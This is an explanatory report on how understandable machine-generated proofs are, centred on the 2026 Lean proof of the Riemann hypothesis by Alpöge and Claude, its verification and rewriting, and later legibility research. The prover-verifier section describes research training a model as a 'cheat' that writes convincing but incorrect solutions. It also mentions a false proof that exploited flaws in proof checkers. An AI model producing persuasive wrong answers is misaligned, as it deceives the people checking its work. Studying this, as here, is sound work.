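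Whether a person or a machine wrote a proof is not a good guide to how hard it is to read either. Ruffini and Mochizuki wrote proofs that other mathematicians struggled to follow, while a language model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture needed only modest simplification. Among the machine proofs, the hardest to understand came from programs that searched through cases or equations. The language models, trained on human mathematics, mostly used concepts that specialists already knew. These cases give little support to the view that a larger memory is enough to make a machine's proofs incomprehensible.

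The 2026 cases do not show that people now digest proofs faster. People could only have digested a 2026 proof by December if it took them less than a year, so any proof that will take 25 years still looks unfinished. The unit distance and Navier–Stokes problems were also famous enough to attract excellent readers immediately, and most of the October papers won't get that much attention.

All of these proofs are well known because they are unusually long, important or controversial. Researchers could get a fairer picture by asking specialists to read 50 randomly chosen October papers. They could record how long each reader took and whether the reader could then explain the main idea to a colleague. Repeating this with 50 human-written papers on similar problems would show how much of the difficulty comes from the machines.

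## The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its rewriting

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, and a formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are up to any given number. Up to a million, the estimate is about 78,628 primes, and the actual count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, implies that the error in the estimate grows hardly faster than the square root of that number. Up to a trillion, whose square root is a million, the formula gives about 37.6 billion primes, which is too high by 38,263.

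Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, it is an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ⋯

At s = 2, for example, the total is about 1.645. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, explains Leonhard Euler's discovery that the same total is a product with one factor for each prime, which is why the function carries information about primes. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. In Lean this takes one line:

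`∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2`

In words, if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". The proof of November 2026 therefore settled all of those too.

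### Seventeen million lines and no paper

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, related functions that describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. The release consisted of a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, says it is seven times the size of Mathlib and that only one of the files contained any comments.

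Alpöge did not release a paper. According to Fukui, he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and thought it would be wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his note, in which he says that he steered the work towards the right setting, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The note's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November, so after about six weeks of work the person who knew the proof best could not yet explain all of it.

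### Certified in a day

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. They applied four criteria that Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the release:

1. The formal statement has to be the right one. The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
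2. The files have to compile without errors. Dozens of people compiled them and got the same result.
3. The files have to prove that statement and not a different one with the same name. An author could otherwise define some easier function and call it zeta. Volunteers wrote a short file that takes the statement straight from Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
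4. The proof has to be valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

According to the log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), all the files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, and Lean's kernel had accepted every one by about 18:17. The independent checker nanoda accepted the whole proof at 19:05, after running for less than half an hour.

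The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July had shown that a single proof could exploit flaws in both Lean's kernel and nanoda at once. Two of the other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checks on an exported copy, so any malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered.

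None of these people needed to know how the proof works, and reading parts of it could be misleading. In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) replies to Nielsen, a critic who had followed the argument down from the main theorem. Nielsen found a condition meant to express something about geometry, but the code defined it as "true", so everything satisfied it. Nielsen concluded that the proof was an empty tautology.

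Schiller spent 52 hours compiling the proof on a 20-core machine and traced the 1,478,219 items that the theorem depends on. The empty condition was among them, as Nielsen had said. The proof creates a certificate that the condition holds and passes it along, but Schiller found no step that uses the certificate's contents. In any case, a proof can contain pointless steps and still be valid. Someone who proves that 5 = 2 + 3 and also remarks that 2 = 2 has still proved that 5 = 2 + 3.

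Schiller does not claim to know what the condition is for, or that anyone could remove it. A human author would normally delete a step with no purpose or explain why it was there, so readers expect every step to matter. Part of Nielsen's mistake was reading the code with that expectation.

### How many pages?

Alpöge's note mentions a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he did not publish. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he admitted this was a joke a few days later, and gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge apologised and said he had expected mathematicians to see the humour, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤*, 2026).

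Alpöge said that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, "so I went off the Lean to lengthmaxx". This suggests that he deliberately had the text padded out from the formal proof, but it doesn't establish whether a 250,000-page document ever existed. Neither figure measures how much explanation the argument needs, and Alpöge wrote that he expected most of the material to prove unnecessary.

At least one estimate is based on the joke. Jay assumes that the 14.7 million lines of the original code correspond to 250,000 pages, and calculates that a later version with 76,000 lines would fill a little under 1,300. If the original is taken as 60,000 pages instead, the same calculation gives about 310. Such conversions are of little use, since at the ratio of lines to pages for Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 76,000 lines would correspond to less than one page of Wiles's paper.

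### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers started trying to shorten the formal proof as soon as it came out. Jay describes a project that deleted code the final theorems did not use. It could remove only about 8%, and the shortened version never compiled. In a larger effort, about two hundred people merged files and removed what seemed superfluous, which cut the total by about a sixth. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, published two far shorter versions.

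| Version | Files | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 175,187 | 17,374,215 |
| Volunteers' version, 25 November | 47,885 | 14,583,569 |
| Readable edition, 26 November | 802 | 478,591 |
| Compact edition, 25 November | 792 | 112,827 |

These counts include comments and blank lines; without them, the readable edition has about 300,000 lines and the compact one 76,000. The readable edition's figures are for the copy that the Lean community adopted as its main version. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, whereas an ordinary computer can build the new proof in an hour or two. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the compact edition proves exactly the same five theorems and that six kernels accepted it.

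Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) asked in *Pruned or Rewritten?* how the proof had become so much shorter. The readable edition could have been the volunteers' version with the unneeded parts cut, or a new text. Its authors had already called it a rewriting, so the researchers set out to measure how thorough the rewriting was.

They compared the declarations in the two versions, counting two as a match in any of three cases:

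- They had the same full name.
- They had the same short name and the same statement.
- They had different names but the same statement, at least 40 characters long.

Only 47 of the 26,018 declarations in the readable edition (0.18%) had a match in the volunteers' version. Nine of the 47 were the five main theorems and the four definitions needed to state them, which the rewriters had to keep. Most of the others had statements so short that they could easily match by chance, and only 15 of the 47 had statements of 20 characters or more. The volunteers, by contrast, had mostly preserved Alpöge's text, and 92% of their declarations had a match in the original.

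This test compares only the wording of statements, so it would treat a + b = b + a and x + y = y + x as different. Some old lemmas may therefore remain in the new proof with new names and letters. A looser test found few signs of this. Among 14,901 long statements in the readable edition, only 59 began with the same 60 characters as a statement in the volunteers' version. But this test could also miss a lemma with renamed variables.

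Takamatsu and colleagues also calculated how much deletion could have saved. They marked every declaration used in the proofs of the five main theorems, then every declaration used in the proofs of those, and so on until they found no more. They marked 826,654 of the 871,784 declarations in the volunteers' version, and these contained 97.2% of the lines, so deleting the rest would save only 2.8%. This is less than the 8% that the earlier project saved, but the volunteers had already removed many declarations that looked unused.

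So nearly everything in the long version was used, although most of it was unnecessary. Similarly, adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions. Every one contributes to the answer, so none can be deleted, but someone who knows that the total is 100 × 101 / 2 can replace them all with that formula.

Widely used declarations were not much more likely than rarely used ones to have a match in the readable edition. Of the 5,507 that at least a hundred other files used, only 17 had one. Repetition also explains little of the reduction. About 9% of the declarations in the volunteers' version had the same statement as another, and about 12% did little more than pass on an earlier result. Removing all of these would still have left nearly four-fifths of the declarations.

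The new proof is shorter because it has about one thirty-third as many declarations. Their average length hardly changed, from 13.5 lines to 13.6. Greater use of Mathlib doesn't explain the shorter length either, because the number of outside results used per declaration fell slightly, from 29.5 to 28.4.

In the Riemann proof, as in Mathlib, the steady average length of a declaration is weak evidence of how much readers can hold in memory. Claude helped write both versions of the proof and may have picked up the usual length from human code.

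### What readers gain from a shorter proof

At ten seconds a line, reading the original without a break would take five and a half years. Reading the code in the compact edition would take about 210 hours, which is long but feasible for a determined person. The readable edition is also better organised. It separates a general library, which can be read on its own, from the parts specific to this proof, whereas the main parts of the volunteers' version all depend on one another.

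According to the notes that accompany the new editions, "No mathematician has read it through". Someone who did might still not see why the theorem is true. The rewriters published a readable edition about four times as long as the shortest one, with explanations and a guide to navigating it, so they evidently did not think the shortest text was the clearest. Compact code can be harder to read because one command may tell Lean to find several steps by itself, and the code then doesn't show the reasoning.

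Rewriting a proof also has a drawback for anyone who has started to study it. After this rewriting, readers had to start again with an almost entirely new text, and guides that pointed to lemmas in the original no longer matched the main version. If a proof is shortened only by deletion, readers can still find the remaining lemmas under their old names.

The rewriting is relevant to Ruelle's fear of theorems whose proofs have no reasonably brief translation into human language. Most of the proof's seventeen million lines came from the way Alpöge and Claude had written it, and Claude and a few people removed them within five days, although the original length had made the proof look like an example of what Ruelle feared. A machine's first proof can therefore be much longer than it has to be. Claude also seems to have been able to write concisely without a small memory, once it had a reason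 to.

Jay reports that the closing argument took up only 6.6% of the original. The rest built the tools for it, including established theories that Mathlib did not yet contain. Specialists already know some of these theories and would not have to learn them from the code. But they still had to work out what the argument was, which they did not have to do for Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Stepanov's method and the chain of lifts

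Mathematicians proved a simpler counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in the twentieth century. It concerns the number of solutions to an equation in arithmetic where numbers wrap round, as hours do on a clock. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to put an upper limit on this number. The idea is to build a polynomial that is zero at every solution, preferably several times over, as (x − 3)⁵ is at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 100 can have at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero five times over at every solution, there can be at most 20 solutions.

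Mathematicians recognise a repeated zero of a polynomial by differentiating, because the derivative is also zero there. The need to differentiate is the obstacle to using Stepanov's method for ordinary primes. Alpöge writes in the note that it would require "something like differentiating whole numbers".

The proof uses theta lifts instead. A theta lift is an established technique that turns one highly symmetrical function into another with a different kind of symmetry. In Alpöge's account, each lift takes the place of one extra repetition of a zero, and the proof chains many lifts together. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, so the sum up to a million would need about a thousand lifts. Alpöge picked out this suggestion as the line that would most astonish other mathematicians.

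*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the proof into 14 components. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. The chains of lifts, together with other tools from number theory, give an upper limit on certain sums over primes. The limit is x to a power only slightly greater than 1/2. It holds throughout long stretches of numbers, such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and there are such stretches as far out as anyone cares to look.
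2. If zeta had a zero with real part 0.6, these sums would swing up and down by about x⁰·⁶, which would eventually break the limit. The same reasoning rules out any real part above 1/2.
3. Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros come in mirror pairs, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6. No such partner exists, so all these zeros have real part exactly 1/2.

The last two steps use well-understood methods, and Lean has checked them separately, assuming the limit in the first step. Nearly all the difficulty is in establishing that limit. As with the four-colour proof, a mathematician can follow the outline without learning why the hardest part is true.

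### Guides to the proof

Rubinstein's guide goes further into the hard part than the outline does. He posted a 164-page version on 21 November and expanded it to 265 pages the next day, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. It covers only the zeta function, and he aims to write it in the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, which it leaves unproved. Rubinstein calls it a working draft and lists what he still has to write up.

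Other guides help readers navigate the proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* draws every file of the original as a rectangle, coloured by field of mathematics, which readers can click to see the code. A program assigns the fields, and its assignments match a language model's reading only about half the time. According to Fukui, AI agents have also written a unit-by-unit commentary on the compact edition, but no person had refereed the commentary.

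The proof drew many readers because the problem is famous. Takamatsu and colleagues count at least 89 preprints about it within six days, nine of them on verification. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which is a full prose version judging by its title, appeared by the end of the month. Its references include work on unitary representations, Schur functors and the p-adic interpolation of Eisenstein–Kronecker numbers, and few mathematicians know all of these subjects. The paper is too recent for others to have worked through it, so what Terence Tao calls the digestion of a proof has just begun.

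Jack Thorne, a number theorist, gave a talk about the proof at Cambridge on 1 December. He works on automorphic forms and Galois representations, both of which the proof uses. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre. The talk shows that a leading specialist had found something to explain eleven days after the release, though the size of the audience does not prove that people understand the proof. Landymore had called the proof "basically incomprehensible" three days before the talk, and De Toffoli and Duede call it an empty triumph.

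### Whether the proof contains new concepts

In March 2026 Tao said that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. Zador, who is not a mathematician, compared it with four other formal proofs by sorting the steps of all five into 35 fields. The Riemann proof's steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five proofs.

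These numbers fit the idea of a new connection, but they are rough. Zador's program sorted the steps by the names of files and the results in them. The Riemann proof also had to build many tools that Mathlib lacked, and it would appear to cover fewer fields if it could have cited them instead. It would be fairer to count only the closing argument, or to repeat the comparison with the compact edition.

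The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "the new ideas in this proof", and the long chain of theta lifts seems to be one. Theta lifts and Stepanov's method both existed already, but using so many lifts to replace repeated zeros is new. Whether this becomes a concept in its own right depends on whether it is useful for other problems. On 29 November the company Axiom posted a proof of a similar hypothesis for the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. Alpöge had expected his method to extend in this direction. If Axiom used the idea, it had already proved useful after nine days, though perhaps to machines before people.

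Either way, the proof does not look like the alien mathematics that the argument from memory predicts. A language model with a larger memory than a human's combined human concepts on a scale that people would probably have found too laborious to attempt. The larger memory may have helped with the scale, but Alpöge and Claude worked together, and the note does not separate their contributions well enough to show this.

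### A 940-page proof by a person

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, made public a manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, *The Music of the Primes*. It proposes a different proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) describes it as "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad of Stanford had been examining it for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good". They had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text before announcing it.

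The Chinese financial news service 财联社 reports in *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) that the manuscript runs to 940 pages and took about 12 years. Masullo began it as one of Conrad's graduate students. He considered the mathematics finished and the writing incomplete, but he also said the draft was not fit to circulate and that he knew it contained many errors.

About eight hours after the manuscript appeared, mathematicians who had read it with the help of AI reported problems. One important calculation seemed to be wrong, and one conclusion did not follow from the preceding argument. The part that should derive the final result was a placeholder that neither stated nor proved the central theorem. By 25 November Conrad was saying that the manuscript was undergoing major revision, and until that is done Masullo's proof is only a proposed one.

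Landymore compares the length of Masullo's manuscript with the 60,000 pages of Alpöge's unpublished text. The human version looks far shorter partly because Masullo could cite published theorems, his draft lacks its conclusion, and Alpöge seems to have padded his text as a joke. It would be better to compare a finished version of Masullo's argument with a prose account of Alpöge's written by specialists for other specialists.

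Because the manuscript was written for people, readers could point to particular faults within hours, although no program could have checked it in that form. Vakil asked people to formalise it. If Masullo can repair it, mathematicians will have two proofs of the same theorem, one written for readers from the start and one that reached them as code, and could test which is easier to learn from.

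## Trials of making machine results understandable

Researchers have tried to make machine results clearer by shortening proofs, reordering their steps, translating them into prose, and training models to write for a weaker reader. They have mostly judged these attempts by counting symbols or using another program. The main exceptions are an OpenAI study in which 75 people judged solutions to school mathematics problems, and a study in which four chess grandmasters tried to learn from the program AlphaZero.

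### What makes a Lean proof hard to read

In 2023 the mathematician Alex Kontorovich described a nightmare in which AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines of code that nobody could understand. Macbeth (2025) quoted this in *Proofs and the tools they use*, a talk for mathematicians, and then went through AI-written Lean proofs of competition problems, comparing many of them with versions she had cleaned up by hand. Much of the AI-written code was irrelevant. The models also underused Lean's automatic commands, spelling out steps that one command could have covered. Macbeth points out that their developers had trained them only to produce valid proofs, with no reward for short or clear ones.

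Removing the clutter still leaves many ways to prove a theorem, and Macbeth prefers proofs with few steps, each of which calls a standard algorithm to do one well-defined job. One of her examples is a 1987 problem about whole numbers x and y that satisfy this equation:

y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517

She first proves that y² is at most 517, so y lies between −22 and 22, and then has Lean check all 45 cases. The bound holds because the equation rearranges to (3x² + 1)(y² − 10) = 507, and the first factor is at least 1. A reader can take in the whole plan at once and leave the cases to Lean.

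Macbeth calls this style "hard to write but easy to read". Proofs written this way don't always show where an idea came from. A 1983 Olympiad problem asks for a proof that a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) is never negative when a, b and c are the sides of a triangle. Macbeth's solution uses a sum of three products like (a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)², none of which can be negative in a triangle. Expanding the sum and halving it gives the original expression. A patient reader can check this without understanding how anyone would think of such a sum.

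Macbeth suggests several reasons why AI systems rarely write this way. Some of the commands date only from 2022, and one replaces itself with its own output, so it never appears in the finished code that models learn from. People rarely write in this style either. Her criteria come from expert judgement rather than a test, and they suit readers who already know what the algorithms do.

### Shortening a proof

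Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a fairly small language model to shorten Lean proofs written by other models. A simple program first deletes commands that do nothing. The model then suggests many shorter versions, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the process starts again from the shortest that remains. The researchers measured length in tokens of Lean code:

| Source of problems | Proofs | Average length before | Average length after | Average reduction |
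|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competitions | 194 | 334 | 75 | 88% |
| Putnam university competition | 75 | 1,468 | 811 | 57% |
| 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 4 | 22,665 | 11,737 | 50% |

The last column shows the average of the percentages saved on each proof, so short and long proofs count equally. The long proofs, which most need shortening, shrank least. One of the Olympiad proofs still had more than 20,000 tokens after shortening.

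One of the school problems gives three equations and asks for a proof that abc = −56:

3a + b + c = −3

a + 3b + c = 9

a + b + 3c = 19

The original proof has 214 tokens and begins like this:

```
have h₃ : b = a + 6 := by
  have h₃₁ : -a + b = 6 := by
    have h₃₂ : (a + 3 * b + c) - (3 * a + b + c) = 9 - (-3) := by
      linarith
    linarith
  linarith
```

The command `linarith` looks for a way to get the result by combining linear equations and inequalities. Without the nesting, the whole proof goes as follows:

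1. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives b = a + 6.
2. Subtracting the first from the third gives c = a + 11.
3. Putting both into the first gives 5a + 17 = −3, so a = −4.
4. Therefore b = 2 and c = 7.
5. The product is −4 × 2 × 7 = −56.

The shortened proof has 11 tokens:

```
have : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith
```

This proof gets a = −4 from the equations, substitutes that value, and leaves the rest to `nlinarith`, which also tries multiplying known facts together. Someone who knows these commands may find it clean and easy to read. But neither b = 2 nor c = 7 appears in it, so a student wondering where −56 comes from would learn more from the original, even though it is clumsy. The five steps in prose, which are neither the longest version nor the shortest, would probably suit that student best.

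The other benefits that Gu and colleagues measured were for machines. A model trained on the shortened proofs did about 2% better on a standard test than one trained on the originals, and 28% of the shortened proofs ran at least one and a half times as fast. Others ran much more slowly because the model that shortened them had replaced an efficient argument with a brief instruction to try every case.

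Trimming can shorten a proof only to a limited extent. *AXLE* (2026) describes a tool that deletes unused steps by fixed rules and undoes any deletion that breaks the proof. In *Par for the Proof* (2026), a program tried 2,302 small changes to one proof and kept 42 of them, which cut it from 313 tokens to 189. An AI agent then proved the same theorem in 34 tokens, using a different argument that no series of small changes would have reached. The Riemann proof also shrank far more through rewriting than through deletion.

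### Other ideas of a better proof

*ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose what to improve in a proof. The model can reduce the number of steps or of library lemmas named, or divide the proof into more parts. These goals can conflict. In one example, the model turned a very short proof about logic into a longer one with two named parts. Naming fewer lemmas may also leave the reader with less explanation, because commands such as `simp` can use many facts without displaying them.

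The researchers tested the model on research mathematics that people had formalised, where there was less to cut. When the goal was brevity, it shortened about 13% of the proofs and saved an average of a third of a step across all of them. The original ImProver, which used GPT-4o, saved slightly more steps but did worse on the other two goals. Ahuja and colleagues call their measures proxies and did not ask maintainers of Lean libraries which versions they preferred.

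More recent work has added measures but has not involved readers. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) describes the Lean Refactor Arena, a set of 60 tasks that compares proofs by length, by how much work they take to check, and by whether they run in several versions of Lean. These measures matter to people who maintain a library. But even a short, fast proof may need what Kontorovich calls "canonization". In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu explains this as making a piece of mathematics general, reusable and compatible with the rest of its field.

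### Keeping fewer facts on the board

A measure closer to working memory is the number of earlier facts that later steps still need. *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah, 2026) used it to reorder 47,248 proofs in the main library of Metamath, another proof assistant. The paper compares a proof to a lecture in which the speaker writes each result on a blackboard and erases it after its last use.

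Suppose that D follows from B and C, and the conclusion E follows from A and D. The speaker can present the same five facts in different orders:

| Order | Facts on the board after each step | Most at once | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 9 |
| B, C, D, A, E | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 7 |

The second order is easier for the audience because A doesn't go on the board until shortly before it is used. Metamath's own order suits its checking program, but it often introduces facts long before they are needed. Its proof that there is no largest prime starts with a fact that it doesn't use until step 48. The new order moves that fact to step 47, and the largest number of facts on the board at once falls from nine to six. The total falls from 224 to 137.

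Across the whole library, reordering lowered the total by 14% on average for proofs that use each result only once, and by 25% for the others. The proofs stayed the same length, and the program took less than four seconds for all of them.

In Metamath's original order, the typical proof never requires keeping more than five facts available at once, which is close to the usual estimates of working memory. This is poor evidence that memory shaped these proofs, because a typical proof has only 15 steps and could hardly require many more. A random order also required about as few facts as the original.

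Lindsay and colleagues did not test readers, and their two measures sometimes conflict. For one proof, the new order cut the total from 31 to 27 but raised the peak from three facts to four. They suspect that the lower total outweighs a brief peak, but only an experiment could settle the question. They also count a long formula the same as a short one.

### From Lean to prose

Most mathematicians can't read Lean, so another approach is to translate formal proofs into ordinary mathematical writing. *AIProver* (2026) explains that this is easier than translating prose into a formal language because a formal theorem includes every assumption. A theorem in prose may leave out an assumption, such as that a set is not empty, and the translator has to guess. Translations into prose mostly go wrong by omitting something or changing the meaning.

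*Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (2025) describes a method that translates each step using templates, summarises groups of steps, and then summarises the summaries. Its translations of university-level proofs contained 86% of the key points. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) instead proposes translating by fixed rules, which critics say produce stiff, unnatural prose. A mathematician who doesn't know Lean can use a rule-based translation to check whether a language model has formalised the theorem they meant.

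The 86% figure measures what the texts contain, but a text can include every key point and still make those points hard to find. According to Panidapu, Terence Tao said at a Stanford symposium in May 2026 that language models may give a deep inequality as much space as an obvious simplification. A mathematician would stop at the inequality and say where else it might be useful. Few studies seem to test whether people learn anything from translated proofs.

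A translator also depends on what the formal proof spells out. The 214-token proof about a, b and c would translate into a decent school solution. A faithful translation of the 11-token version would contain only the value a = −4 and the claim that the result follows, because the code leaves the values of b and c to an automatic command. Shortening a proof before translating it can therefore remove the explanation the reader wanted.

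### Writing for a weaker reader

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested human readers in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, on school problems such as working out the age of someone's father. When they rewarded a model only for right answers, it gave many more of them, but it began solving each problem in several ways and eventually wrote solutions that were largely unintelligible.

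They therefore trained the strong model together with a weaker checker, which had taken about a thousandth as much computing power to build. Each round had two stages:

1. The checker learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The strong model practised two roles. As a helper, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the checker found convincing. As a cheat, it earned them for convincing but incorrect solutions.

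The next checker then trained on the cheat's solutions, so a trick that had worked once would be less likely to work again.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) tested whether training with the checker helped people. Seventy-five contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The study collected 15,983 judgements and left out four people who did no better than guessing. People made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model rewarded only for right answers as on solutions from less heavily trained versions. Training with the checker avoided this problem. People became faster and more accurate from round to round, and by the end they judged the helper's solutions as accurately as those the model had written before any of this training.

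When trained to be legible, the model gained only half as much accuracy as when trained for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at 60% of problems solved instead of 80%.

To write clearly, the strong model needed a checker with limits but not a small memory of its own, since its memory was the same throughout. This fits the point Boguraev and colleagues make about people writing mathematics for other people. The checker also had to be smaller than the strong model, but not too much smaller. Training became unstable when the checker was ten times smaller, and the solutions were again hard to read when it was as large as the strong model. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that poorly chosen settings caused these failures.

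Judging a solution to a school problem in 45 seconds tests whether a person can follow it, and they could pass without learning why the method works. The training method also needs problems with known answers. Another worry is that it trains a skilled cheat. In a pilot study, people found the cheat's mistakes harder to spot in later rounds. This is weak evidence because only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected them. Checking in Lean would remove this danger for a formal proof, but not for a prose explanation of it.

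Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another explain the solution. Kim and Lee tried this with two small, older models. They first trained a solver, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a weak checker without changing the answer:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for right answers | 57.0% |
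| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and explain | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared. Mathematicians work similarly when they solve a problem in rough notes and then write the paper. But Kim and Lee did not test human readers, and could say only that the translator's solutions generally became shorter and better organised. They note that the single model may also have scored poorly because it had no chance to reason before writing its explanation.

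### Teaching grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in it that the best human players lacked. They looked for patterns in the activity of its neural network that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected, and kept a pattern only if it passed two tests:

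- **Novelty.** The pattern had to be more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.
- **Teachability.** The researchers showed examples to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. The examples had to help it choose the stronger version's moves in new positions.

They then picked positions that showed each remaining pattern clearly and used them as puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names the four as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same patterns.

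All four grandmasters did better the second time. The researchers call the study preliminary, and with so few players, practice or luck could explain some of the gain. AlphaZero's choice counted as the right answer, so the scores measure how well the players had learned to predict it. The researchers did not put the concepts into words, and relied on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from examples. A player could therefore have picked up a pattern without being able to explain it.

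Work on another chess program also suggests that strong play can rely on unfamiliar ideas. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 85% accuracy in detecting human concepts, such as control of the centre, in the early layers of the program's network. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the program's strength. These layers may contain concepts that people lack, or familiar concepts in a form that the method could not detect.

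Experts in chess and mathematics both rely on a large store of learned patterns, and AlphaZero is a better place to look for concepts unfamiliar to humans than a language model trained on human textbooks. But a chess position fits on one small board, while a good mathematical example may take pages to set out. A chess player who senses the right move also doesn't have to justify it, whereas mathematicians have to define a concept precisely enough for other people to prove theorems with it. Mathematicians can, however, prove that a concept has the properties they expect, an advantage over the grandmasters, who had to take AlphaZero's judgement largely on trust.

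The test for teachability could be useful in mathematics too. Researchers could show a weaker model a new lemma from a machine proof, along with a few examples of its use, and see whether the model then solved problems it had failed to solve before. Mathematicians would need to study only the lemmas that passed. The OpenAI study gives some reason to hope that what helps a weak model also helps people, but its problems were far easier than those in research papers.

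## What mathematicians and philosophers say understanding is for

Shortening, reordering and translating machine proofs takes time that mathematicians could spend on other work. Whether that time is well spent depends on what people still want from a proof once a computer has confirmed it is correct.

### Understanding as the product of mathematics

In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn proposed that mathematicians clearly label speculative results to keep them apart from proved ones. The topologist William Thurston thought this encouraged a mistaken idea of progress. In his 1994 reply, which Collas (2026) quotes in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Thurston wrote, "What we are producing is human understanding." He compared measuring mathematics by its theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes. Every line would be correct, but a reader would learn little.

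Timothy Gowers gives an example from childhood in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026). At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote down the differences between neighbouring cubes, and then the differences between those:

| Row | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
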